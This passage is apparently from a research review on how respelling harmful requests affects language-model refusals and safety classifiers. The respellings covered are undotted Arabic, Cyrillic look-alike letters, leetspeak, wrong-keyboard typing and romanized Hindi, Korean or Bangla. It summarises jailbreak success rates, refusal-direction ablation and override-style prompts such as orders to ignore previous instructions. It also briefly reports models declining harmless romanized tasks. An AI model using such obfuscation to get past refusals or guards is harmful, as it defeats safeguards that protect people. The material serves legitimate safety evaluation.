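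Rom and Bar tested CAMeLBERT, an Arabic language model, on two tasks after removing the dots from the letters. Its F1 score (out of 100) fell from 70.6 to 44.9 for recognising positive and negative opinions, and from 81.4 to 9.2 for finding names of people, places and organisations. The model's tokenizer had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and replaced anything it couldn't match with a single "unknown" token, so the model often received no information about a word. A byte-level tokenizer would have passed on at least some pieces of the word.

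The tokenizer caused most of the drop in scores. When Rom and Bar removed the dots from its vocabulary too, so that it recognised undotted words, the scores rose to 64.5 and 72.9 without further training. This made about a fifth of the tokens identical to others, but the model could usually work without the distinction.

Alomari and colleagues trained models on undotted Arabic from the start. These models did about as well as models trained on normal text in tasks such as classification and translation. So did models trained on text that no human could read because the researchers had assigned the letters to the 19 shapes at random. A model evidently doesn't need dots or sensible letter shapes if it was trained on enough text written the same way. Undotted posts cause trouble much more because they are rare in training data than because they contain less information.

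There is some evidence that larger models cope better. *A Tale of Two Scripts* (2025) studies Judeo-Arabic, which is Arabic written in Hebrew letters, some of them with added dots. It reports that GPT-4o, when correcting a letter-by-letter conversion into Arabic script, got 90.4% of words right with the dots and 86.4% without them. The difference is small partly because many words never had dots. Among words that did, removing the dots lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 72.1%, and for words with several dotted letters, accuracy without the dots was only 31.5%.

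A writer can also move dots or change their number instead of removing them. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) made such changes to tweets that five models had learned to classify as positive or negative. They also added vowel signs, the small marks that writers normally leave out.

| Model | Correct, original tweets | Correct, letters with other dots | Correct, vowel signs added |
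|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT | 99% | 86% | 94% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 45% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 17% | 15% |
| AraBERT | 94% | 0% | 2% |

Alajmi and colleagues think MARBERT did best because its training data included many tweets in dialect and in mixed scripts. The figures for changed dots probably overstate the problem. The researchers made separate altered tweets for each model and measured similarity to the original by computer instead of asking readers. Changing the dots on one letter can turn بيت ("house") into بنت ("girl"), so some tweets may have changed meaning. Vowel signs are a fairer test because they are correct Arabic when the writer chooses the right ones, and children's books and the Quran use them throughout. Neither change was tested on harmful content.

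Persian and Arabic also have look-alike letters. The Persian word for "apple", سیب, has the Persian yeh (U+06CC) in the middle. With the Arabic yeh (U+064A) it is سيب, which looks the same because the two letters differ visibly only at the end of a word or standing alone. The letter k has a similar pair, U+06A9 in Persian and U+0643 in Arabic. Persian speakers who type on a device set to Arabic produce the Arabic versions without noticing, and Unicode normalization doesn't merge them with the Persian ones. Measurements of whether this affects refusals or guard models are hard to find.

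### Leetspeak, from light to dense

Leetspeak began among early computer users and is still common in games and user names. It can replace one letter with a digit, as in "h0use", replace several, as in "h0u53", or build letters from combinations of symbols, as in "|-|0|_|53". Light forms are easy to read because the remaining letters narrow down the possibilities, but dense forms take practice.

The same digit can also stand for a sound, as the 8 does in "gr8" ("great"). A leetspeak reader would take the 7 in the Arabizi word "7elw" ("sweet") for a T. Unicode's list of confusable characters is little help here. It links 1 with l because they look nearly identical in many fonts, but it doesn't link 3 with E because they look less alike.

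Leetspeak and look-alike letters pose almost opposite problems for moderation. A human moderator notices leetspeak at once but can't tell a Cyrillic а from a Latin a. Software can find the Cyrillic letter by checking code points, but leetspeak is harder for it to detect because the same digits appear in prices, dates and phone numbers. Leetspeak can also be part of a shared joke or a group's style, while look-alikes have no such social use because readers don't know they are there.

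The best evidence of leetspeak in real conversations comes from Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Roblox is a gaming platform with nearly 144 million daily users, many of them children, and its filter replaces blocked text with hash marks. The researchers recorded the chat window in four popular games and extracted about 2 million messages sent by 105,214 users. The filter had fully or partly masked about 4% of them.

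To see how people reacted to the filter, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages it had repeatedly masked. They identified six techniques: leetspeak, altered spelling, code words, rewording, testing what the filter would allow, and splitting a message over several lines. Splitting was the most common. In one example of leetspeak, a user whose message had just been blocked wrote "n@me" for "name".

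Kaushik and colleagues don't report how often people used leetspeak or how often it worked, and their method could not have produced a success rate. The recordings show the chat after filtering, so any leetspeak the filter caught appears only as hash marks. The users were also chosen because the filter had masked their messages many times, so they aren't typical of Roblox players.

Some of the apparent leetspeak may be transcription errors. A program read the text from video images, and such programs commonly confuse S with 5. One of the examples of leetspeak is "CHAT5" for "chats", a harmless word that a user would have little reason to disguise. The researchers note that the program often read hash marks as the letter H or the digit 4.

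### How chat models handle both

Maddula's test of small models, which distinguished harmful help from misreading, allows a direct comparison of look-alikes and leetspeak. For the look-alike version, a program replaced common letters with Cyrillic look-alikes wherever they occurred and added an emoji. For the leetspeak version, it replaced six letters with digits and added two emoji. The table shows each model's results on 300 harmful requests.

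| Model | Harmful help, plain English | Harmful help, look-alikes | Misread, look-alikes | Harmful help, leetspeak | Misread, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3% | 9.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.3% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 58.7% | 18.3% | 8.3% | 84.3% |
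| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 4.0% |

Look-alikes made little difference to most of these models. Across the first five, the rate of harmful help fell from 22.9% in plain English to 16.9% with look-alikes, but the whole decrease came from Mistral. For the other four together, the rate was 5.8% in plain English and 6.4% with look-alikes, and none of the individual increases was statistically significant. These models could mostly read the altered text, and they mostly still refused harmful requests.

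Leetspeak was much harder for the models to read. In one case, Mistral took "573p-by-573p" ("step-by-step") as a request for an image measuring 573 by 573 pixels. Tokenizers generally separate digits from letters, so the model would have received 5, 7 and 3 followed by a "p", which looks like a number of pixels. The reported share of misreadings is probably somewhat too high, since a person who checked 29 of the misreading labels, in leetspeak and two other heavily altered forms, confirmed only 19. The models were also compressed versions, which may read unusual text less well than the full ones.

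Gemma 2 9B is the exception. It rarely misread leetspeak but gave harmful help much less often than it did for requests in plain English, which looks like extra caution. The added emoji may explain this better than the digits. When Maddula kept the normal spelling and only put the request into a question with two emoji, the model's rate of harmful help fell from 12.0% to 0.3%.

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI and the largest in the test, handled both forms well. Maddula reports this model's results separately because part of its run used different settings, which produced nine empty answers to the look-alike prompts. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) also found this model resistant. Across all the models it tested, however, attacks using look-alikes from other scripts succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, far above Maddula's figures.

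A foreign letter can affect a model's output even when the model understands the words. Llama 3.1 8B produced some Cyrillic text in response to 23 of the 300 look-alike prompts, as if the user had written in Russian. Struppek and colleagues had found a similar effect in image generators. They asked DALL-E 2 for "A photo of an actress" and replaced the letter o with a look-alike from Korean, Arabic or Oriya, a script of eastern India. A single such letter was enough to make the pictures reflect stereotypes of the culture that uses the script. The researchers traced this to the part of the system that encodes the text, which had learned from its training data to associate characters with cultures.

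Current chatbots can often identify look-alikes when asked. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes a search for characters that would confuse chatbots but leave a problem readable to students. Most popular models recognised the common look-alikes and restored the original characters, so the researchers looked for rarer ones. They found a version of the digit 7 that people could easily read but most models could not identify.

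It is easier for a model to identify a substituted character when asked about it than to notice one in a long request, and neither ability shows whether the model would refuse a harmful request. There is little public evidence on how the largest current models respond to harmful requests written with look-alikes or leetspeak. They read unusual text better than small models do, so they probably misread fewer of these requests. Since misreading can accidentally keep a model from providing harmful help, safety then depends more on refusal training.

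### Typing on the wrong keyboard layout

Russian speakers who forget to switch their keyboard from English to Russian type "ghbdtn" when they mean привет ("hello"). The key marked G on an English keyboard produces п on a Russian one, and H produces р. The opposite mistake turns "hello" into "руддщ".

A layout swap preserves only the positions of the keys, not the sound or shape of the word. Many Russian speakers recognise "ghbdtn" because they have seen it often, but they would have to work out a less common word key by key. The swap is therefore closer to a cipher than to the other rewritings, and falls just outside script-based obfuscation. Like romanized writing, though, it is usually innocent.

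Text typed in the wrong keyboard layout is simple to convert back in principle, since each key has one counterpart. But Russian has 33 letters, and some of them share keys with English punctuation. The word хлеб ("bread") becomes "[kt,", which a program may split into a bracket, two letters and a comma before trying to recognise a word. A person may also switch layouts halfway through a message, so a program has to decide which parts to convert. Published tests of how chat models respond to such text are hard to find.

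## Whether refusal training carries over to other scripts

Developers train a model to refuse with a limited set of examples, and they rely on that training to generalize to requests the model has never seen. If a model still refuses a request after its spelling is changed, it has learned something about what the request means, but if it stops refusing, it may have learned to react to particular words, or it may no longer understand the request.

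The standard argument for expecting failures comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, and only afterwards receives safety training on a much narrower one. It therefore picks up many abilities that the safety examples never touch. Wei and colleagues called the resulting failure mismatched generalization: the model's general abilities extend to an unusual input, but its safety training doesn't. Applied to scripts, the argument has four steps:

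1. General training teaches the model to read a written form, such as romanized Hindi.
2. Safety training includes few or no examples in that form.
3. The model refuses only if reading the request produces an internal signal of harm strong enough to trigger a refusal.
4. Without safety examples in that form, the signal can be too weak, so the model understands the request and answers it.

The idea of an internal signal comes from later research. Wei and colleagues could not see inside the commercial models they tested, and describe their evidence as indirect.

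That evidence was stronger for ciphers than for respellings that people can read. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 32 harmful requests and sorted the responses by hand into refusals, answers on the topic, and unclear cases. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude 38%. GPT-4 answered 9% in leetspeak and 3% in normal spelling, a difference of two requests, while Claude answered none in either. Few of the leetspeak responses were unclear, so both models could apparently read the text, and they still refused most of the requests.

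### Reading ability and safety examples

There is good evidence that models learn to connect romanized words with native script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for romanized words inside open models such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2. A model processes text in layers and chooses the next token after the final layer. They applied this last step to earlier layers, which roughly shows what the model would write if it stopped there. When Llama 2 translated the French "porte" ("door") into Hindi, fragments of the romanized word "darwaza" appeared in some of the later layers before the Devanagari letters did.

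They also moved activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, from one prompt into another. For example, they took the activations for "elephant" and inserted them into a prompt for the Hindi word for "sun". If they did this in an early enough layer, the model wrote the Hindi word for "elephant". The method worked similarly whether the source word was in native script or Latin letters, so the models seem to represent its meaning in much the same way in both scripts.

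If both written forms lead to the same internal concepts, and refusal training acts on those concepts, a model should refuse in both forms even if safety examples are missing for one. But Saji and colleagues tested single words in simple tasks, with consistent spellings produced by a program. The harm in a request often depends on how its words combine, and people's romanized spelling varies. A model can also understand a message without acting on it correctly, as Khullar and colleagues found with romanized medical questions.

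Reading ability also varies by model and written form. GPT-4, for example, misunderstood most of the harmful requests in one version of Arabizi. The argument doesn't apply to those requests, because a model can't knowingly help with something it hasn't understood.

The claim that safety training contains few examples in informal spellings is plausible for most of these spellings, but it is harder to check because developers rarely publish their safety examples. Even without such examples, refusal training may still carry over. Zbib and colleagues gave five models safety training in standard Arabic, and all five then refused harmful requests more often in Arabizi as well.

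Refusals can carry over between official scripts too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages, each in its usual script. The table shows the share of requests that three small models answered in six of the 14 languages (these 13 and English).

| Language | Script | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
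|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Korean | Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

The models refused most requests in five scripts, and did worst on Yoruba, which uses the same script as English. A change of script alone therefore doesn't disable refusal. However, the developers may have included some of these languages in safety training, so the results don't show how well refusal extends to a form of text that the training left out.

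### The signal that triggers a refusal

Researchers look for the internal signal by comparing activations. They run many harmful and many harmless requests through a model and record the activations at the same layer and position, usually just after the request ends. They then average each group and subtract:

r = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. To measure how strongly a new request activates it, researchers scale r to length 1 and project the request's activations onto it.

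Real models use thousands of numbers to represent a request, but a toy example with two shows how the signal can fall short. Suppose harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number affects refusal. If the model refuses whenever that number exceeds 3, it refuses a request at (4.5, 1) but answers one at (2.5, 6), even though the 6 may be enough to recognise the second request as harmful.

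Wang and colleagues found that languages largely share the same refusal direction. They calculated it from English requests and removed it from the activations while models processed requests in other languages. The models then answered far more of the harmful requests in every language. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai requests had much the same effect.

A shared direction means that the same trigger is available across written forms, but a request still has to activate it, so the finding doesn't rule out that each form needs its own safety training. In the same study, harmful and harmless requests produced less distinct activations outside English, and the activations of harmful requests that models answered lay between the two groups. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those of refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests. This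 is fairly direct evidence that a weak signal can cause a missed refusal.

However, the measure of separation predicts refusals poorly. It runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for more distinct groups. For Llama it was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. Yet Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, later extended the experiment to three languages with less training data, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 24.7% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English. Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered the rates to 1%, 41% and 43% respectively. The English direction therefore works to some extent in all three languages, but much less well in Bashkir and Tajik. Directions calculated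 from Bashkir or Tajik requests did not reliably weaken refusals in any of the languages.

All three languages use Cyrillic, so the script can't explain the large differences between them. Comparing Tajik with Persian, a close relative written in Arabic letters, would be a good test of script, but Ivanova didn't include Persian. If the model refused far more often in Persian than in Tajik, Tajik's unfamiliar spelling might be part of the reason. A program translated the requests, and reviewers who knew related languages checked them, so some of the answered requests may have been poorly worded or misunderstood.

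Neither study tested romanized requests. They make it plausible that an unfamiliar form could weaken the signal, but they don't measure whether it does.

### Romanization in *Minionese*

Ifebi and colleagues tested romanized requests directly. Their benchmark, *Minionese*, starts from 385 harmful English prompts, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure. They rewrote every pair in 18 languages using four methods: ordinary translation, repeated back-and-forth translation, mixing languages within a sentence, and changing the script. To change the script, a program transliterated French and Spanish into Cyrillic letters and the other languages into Latin letters.

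The table shows the share of translated requests that models didn't refuse, before and after the change of script, wherever the paper gives both figures.

| Language | Model | Usual script | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Aya Expanse 8B | 14% | 98% |
| Hindi | Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 99% |
| Yoruba | Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | Qwen2.5 7B | 90% | 0% |

Llama also refused only 1% of the romanized Korean requests and 3% of the Chinese requests in pinyin. Refusals almost disappeared in the Korean and Hindi comparisons, where only the script changed.

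It is less clear what replaced the refusals, because the study also counts fluent answers to misunderstood questions as successful attacks. Ifebi and colleagues could have used the harmless romanized prompts to check how well the models read the text, but they report using them only to study activations.

Automated scores for romanized answers can also be badly wrong. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) compared a program that scores similarity of meaning with ratings by native speakers. When a model that should have answered in a romanized Indian language returned an English recipe unchanged, the program gave the answer 0.98 out of 1 and the speakers gave it 0 points out of 12. A natural answer in romanized Hindi got a lower score from the program (0.84) but 11 points from the speakers. Ifebi and colleagues used a different kind of judge, which only had to recognise refusals, and it agreed with people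 on a sample. That agreement doesn't show that the answers it didn't count as refusals were harmful.

The results near zero are even harder to interpret. Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little beyond accents, yet Qwen went from answering most of the requests to refusing all of them. A fault in the conversion or scoring seems more likely than a real effect. The paper also reports that Qwen's rate for romanized Russian is 48 percentage points below its English rate, so the English rate would have to be at least 48%. But Wang and colleagues measured 9.6% for the same model in English, on a partly similar set of prompts.

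Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to romanization depends on a language's usual script. The Korean, Hindi and Chinese results fit this, but the Russian result doesn't, since Russian normally uses Cyrillic. French in Cyrillic letters is also a problem for the argument from missing safety examples, because two of the models refused every request written this way even though it must be rare in safety training.

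### What the internal measurements cover

*Minionese* also includes an analysis of why refusals fail. Its main steps are as follows:

1. Record the model's activations after each harmful and harmless prompt.
2. Measure how far apart the two groups are.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify harmful prompts from the activations alone.
4. Calculate a refusal direction from English by subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused ones.
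5. Check whether harmful prompts in each language activate that direction strongly enough to pass a threshold.

The probe identified harmful prompts well in most languages, including Hindi, Turkish and others with a moderate amount of training data, where the models often failed to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues infer that the models represented the harm in these languages but that the signal didn't activate the refusal direction enough, as in the toy example above. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probe did little better than chance in the later layers, so the models probably didn't represent the harm clearly in those languages.

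They give a different explanation for romanized text: romanization destroys the signal of harm before it reaches the refusal mechanism. This is still a hypothesis, because the published comparisons of separation, probe accuracy, and harm and refusal signals all use ordinary translations, not romanized prompts.

If a probe could still detect harm in romanized Korean, the model would have understood the request but failed to refuse, as the argument predicts. Otherwise, the model may have been unable to read the request, and many of the 98% of answers counted as successful may have been useless.

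Even for translated prompts, the results differ between models. If a weak harm signal were the main cause of missed refusals, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. They tended to in Qwen (a correlation of 0.53), but in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68) they tended to have weaker ones. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they haven't tested cause and effect by altering the activations.

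### The opposite result in *IndicJR*

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, found that romanization made attacks less successful. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages. In native script, the average success rate was 75.5%. It fell to 41.6% when a program romanized the prompts and to 48.8% when the program mixed the two scripts line by line. The rate fell in every language, most in Urdu (from 80.0% to 36.9%) and least in Tamil (from 67.9% to 44.8%).

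These percentages measure how often a model agrees to do a harmless task, which is quite different from what the percentages in *Minionese* measure. The tasks in this part of the benchmark use passages from Wikipedia, for example by asking for a summary. The researchers surround them with instructions typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or play a role. The model has to state in a fixed, machine-readable format whether it will comply, refuse or abstain, and the attack counts as successful if the model states that it will comply.

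The same response can therefore count differently in the two studies:

| Response | Ifebi and colleagues | Pattnayak and Chowdhuri |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Correct answer to the request | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded, if the model states that it complies |
| Fluent answer to a misunderstood request | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded, if the model states that it complies |
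| Answer that ignores the required format | No format required | Abstention, so no success |

A model confused by romanized text may answer in the wrong format more often. Under the stated scoring rules, this lowers the success rate in *IndicJR*, while confusion tends to raise it in *Minionese*. Both results can be correct, but neither success rate measures harmful help alone. Kabir and colleagues similarly suspected that Command A+ complied less often with romanized Bangla because it misread the text.

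*IndicJR* also reports that the Indian model Sarvam 1 abstained in 85% of cases but had an attack success rate of 96%. These can't both be shares of the same prompts, so the researchers may have left some or all of the abstentions out of the success rate. If so, formatting errors would not lower the rate in the way the rules suggest, and the cause of the fall would be less certain.

The effect also varied by model. Romanization lowered the rate by 64 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, by 9 points for GPT-4o, and hardly at all for Sarvam 1 and Qwen1.5 7B. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the effect to how tokenizers split romanized text. But the correlations they report are only about 0.3 in magnitude, so tokenization could account for roughly a tenth of the variation.

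When the researchers dropped the required format, almost every attack on the harmless tasks counted as a success, because the models rarely refused. Complying is the right response to a harmless task, so a lower success rate on romanized prompts could be a disadvantage for ordinary users, whose requests the model would decline or fail to carry out. The researchers do mention a harmful request in Odia that several models answered in native script and often refused in Latin letters, but a single example is weak evidence of how common this is.

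### Commercial models with access to the web

The most relevant results on commercial models from 2026 come from Nawal and colleagues. In their tests with web addresses, a model first decides whether to fetch a page that would help with a harmful request, then writes an answer. In one part of the study, they romanized the Hindi and Chinese requests and kept everything else the same. The table shows how often each model fetched the page.

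| Model | English | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin letters | Chinese characters | Pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 24.7% | 67.2% | 23.6% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 39.9% | 47.0% | 43.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 44.1% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 64.9% | 88.5% | 64.2% | 91.5% |
| Average | 39.1% | 43.4% | 69.7% | 43.9% | 74.4% |

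In native script, the average was only slightly higher than in English. Romanization raised it by 26 points for Hindi and 31 for Chinese. It rose in all four models, though only slightly for Gemini. Because the language stayed the same, the increase is strong evidence that the written form affected the decision.

The models may not have understood the romanized requests. The researchers tested comprehension separately and only in native script, where the models correctly summarised about 98% of the Hindi requests and 99% of the Chinese ones. A model that can't read a request may fetch the page by default. Four small models in the same study fetched the page for 92% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, though they understood only 10% of them. The commercial models fetched it for about 95% of harmless English requests, so they appear to do this by default unless they detect a reason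 to decline.

The romanized Hindi also differed from everyday writing. It used a scheme called ITRANS, which writes some sounds with capital letters, so पानी ("water") can become "pAnI", where most people would type "paani" or "pani". The models might have recognised ordinary spellings more easily, although those vary more.

Fetching the page isn't harmful by itself, since the model can still refuse after reading it. The researchers counted harmful answers for requests in native script but reported only page fetches for the romanized ones. The result still matters to developers, because a system with tools may act before it writes anything a person or filter can check.

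### Whether stronger models close the gap

A more capable model may recognise harm in more written forms, but it can also read more of them. Wei and colleagues argued that scaling up models could therefore worsen mismatched generalization. GPT-3.5 gave an unclear response to 91% of their Base64 requests and answered only 3%, far fewer than the stronger GPT-4. Wei and colleagues called for "safety-capability parity", in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model they protect.

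The same could happen with romanized text. A successor to GPT-4 that reads Arabizi fluently would lose the accidental protection of misreading it. Whether it would be more dangerous depends on how much its refusal training has also improved.

Nawal and colleagues found some evidence from translated requests that better reading isn't enough to make models refuse. They examined requests that the commercial models had understood in the separate test, excluding those about copyright. After fetching the page, the models gave harmful answers to 56% of these requests in English and 68% of the same requests in Chinese or Hindi. For four languages with less training data, the rate rose from 48% to 67%. Misunderstanding can't easily explain these increases. But the requests differed in language rather than spelling, so the results support the general idea that safety training is uneven more than the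 specific claim about scripts.

The commercial models were also less likely to fail because they lacked the ability to answer. An audit suggests that 5% of their answers in the four languages with less training data were unusable, compared with 22% for the small models. So when a commercial model doesn't give a harmful answer, it is more likely than a small model to have refused.

Models that reason before answering may also benefit from first writing out what an oddly spelled request means, in words that their refusal training is more likely to have covered. Two older results make this plausible. GPT-4 gave far fewer unsafe answers to transliterated Arabic when researchers told it to restore and translate the text first. In the Base64 tests, it answered 34% of harmful requests when its reply was also in Base64, but 9% when only the request was encoded. Wei and colleagues concluded that the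 text a model has already written influences whether it refuses.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee the right decision, though, since a model could decipher a harmful request and still go on to answer it.

All four commercial models in the romanization test are older than the leading models of late 2026, and comparable tests of the newest ones are hard to find. A good test would pair each request with a romanized version that keeps the same words in the same order, as Kabir and colleagues did for Bangla. It would also include harmless requests and count misunderstandings separately. With an open model, researchers could also measure the refusal signal for the same request in both scripts.

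## Whether content classifiers carry over to other scripts

Guard models, which decide whether a text is harmful, are small, and their developers train them mostly on text in standard spelling. Two studies from autumn 2026, one on Bangla and one on Russian, measured how well guards perform when the written form changes. Both included harmless prompts, so they measured false alarms as well as misses.

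### Nine systems on the same Bangla prompts

For BanglaShield, Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 prompts, most of them from five published safety datasets, and gave each prompt one of four labels. "Safe" prompts request nothing harmful. "Offensive" prompts are insulting or discriminatory but don't ask for harmful help. "Harmful" prompts ask for help with something of low or medium risk, and "severe" prompts ask for help with something dangerous. The researchers count the last three as unsafe when they calculate miss rates.

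A translation model, instructed to change only the script, rewrote every prompt in Latin letters. A second program produced the mixed version. The researchers set aside 2,049 prompts for testing and used the rest to develop their own classifier.

They asked six language models to label the test prompts, and also ran three guard models. One was IndicGuard, which Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained on English text and on machine-translated text in ten South Asian languages, including Bangla.

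| System | Missed, Bangla script | Missed, mixed | Missed, Latin letters | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
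| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of the six models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Mixing in words from other languages made little difference on average. Romanization made a large difference, but not for every model. Gemma 4 31B missed almost the same share in both scripts, so some models can handle romanized Bangla without special preparation.

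PolyGuard and IndicGuard did better than all six language models in Bangla script, but romanization roughly doubled their misses and removed that advantage. The increase was especially large for severe prompts, where PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 44.5% and IndicGuard's from 16.4% to 51.5%.

Romanization changed the three guards' false alarms in different ways. IndicGuard flagged fewer harmless prompts, so it was passing more text of every kind. Llama Guard 3 flagged far more harmless prompts, and PolyGuard both flagged more harmless prompts and missed more harmful ones. A guard has to output a label even when it can't interpret the text, and these results suggest that the default label differs between guards.

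The increases are more reliable than the miss rates. Kabir and colleagues labelled prompts by rule, based on each prompt's category in its original dataset, and some of the rules are debatable. All 520 test prompts from the XSafety dataset count as unsafe, including those in its mental health category. Hassan and Hossain, who also used XSafety prompts for their Bangla benchmark, treat a question about how to talk calmly to a friend who is always negative as harmless. Some of the 47.0% may therefore be harmless prompts that the models labelled sensibly. But each prompt kept its label in all three forms, so doubtful labels can't easily explain the rise to 63.4%.

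### Missing more harm but giving less help

Kabir and colleagues also sent the unsafe prompts to the six language models as ordinary requests. After romanization, Command A+ missed more unsafe prompts when classifying them, yet complied with fewer, probably because it couldn't read them. It labelled 91.7% of all romanized prompts safe, regardless of content. Offensive prompts should get a useful answer, but it gave a suitable reply to only a quarter of the romanized ones.

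TigerLLM, a model built for Bangla, shows the same pattern, so specialising in a language evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can process it in Latin letters. Its compliance fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, and its rate of suitable answers to offensive prompts fell from 75.8% to 32.8%.

GPT-4.1 mini read romanized Bangla much better. It gave suitable answers to 83.8% of the romanized offensive prompts, almost as many as in Bangla script. Its harmful compliance rose from 44.2% to 53.0%. For example, it answered a question about poisoning a fox when the question was written in Latin letters, but refused when it was in Bangla script or mixed text.

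The average across the six models hides this difference. Without a guard, average harmful compliance was slightly lower in Latin letters (34.0%) than in Bangla script (35.8%). With PolyGuard filtering the prompts, it rose from 19.6% in Bangla script to 22.5% in Latin letters. The risk is greatest when the model can read romanized text but the guard can't. This is clearest for GPT-4.1 mini, whose compliance behind PolyGuard rose from 20.3% in Bangla script to 32.4% in Latin letters.

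The researchers also calculated that having each model refuse whatever it had labelled harmful or severe would lower average compliance by only about five percentage points in each written form. Dedicated guards removed more harmful answers but also blocked many prompts that deserved a reply. In Bangla script, PolyGuard blocked 62.1% of the offensive prompts and IndicGuard 63.1%.

### Training on one written form or on three

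Kabir and colleagues built the BanglaShield classifier by fine-tuning MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages, on 7,172 prompts. To find out what carries over between written forms, they trained a separate version on each of the three forms and another on all three together, then tested every version on every form.

The scores below are macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the four labels. A classifier that labelled every prompt safe would score about 13.

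| Training text | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed text | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Classifiers trained on Bangla script transferred well to mixed text, and vice versa, as expected given that the mixed prompts kept about 60% of their words unchanged. The score of the classifier trained on Bangla script fell by more than half on romanized prompts, which contain no Bangla characters. The classifier trained on romanized prompts lost somewhat less when tested on Bangla script, falling from 80.2 to 44.7.

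MuRIL's training data included pairs of texts in native script and Latin letters, so the model had some preparation for connecting the two. Fine-tuning it on safety labels in one script still didn't produce a classifier that worked in the other. This resembles the mismatched generalization seen in refusal training.

Training on all three forms solved most of the problem without lowering the score on Bangla script. The combined version was trained on 21,516 texts, three times as many as each of the others, but these were the same prompts written in three forms. The researchers trained each version only once, so differences of a few points could be chance. The gap between 39.4 and 80.2 on romanized text is much too large to be chance.

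The classifier would likely score lower than 84.4 on everyday messages. The same translation model romanized the training and test prompts, and nobody checked its output by hand. Its spelling is probably more consistent than that of real users.

The test prompts also came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the same rules determined their labels. The classifier could learn those rules, while the language models and other guards had to apply a short description or their own definition of harm. The classifier's miss rate of at most 1.0% in every form partly reflects this advantage. A test on prompts from a dataset it hadn't seen would be more informative.

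The harmless prompts are a further weakness of the test. Of the 698, 576 are product complaints that a program turned into customer-service questions using fixed templates. The classifier labelled all 576 correctly in every form, perhaps by doing little more than recognising the templates. Its published scores imply about 17 false alarms in Bangla script and 23 in Latin letters, all of them among the other 122 harmless prompts. Its false alarm rate on those prompts was therefore roughly 14% in Bangla script and 19% in Latin letters. These rates are much worse than the overall scores suggest, although 122 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

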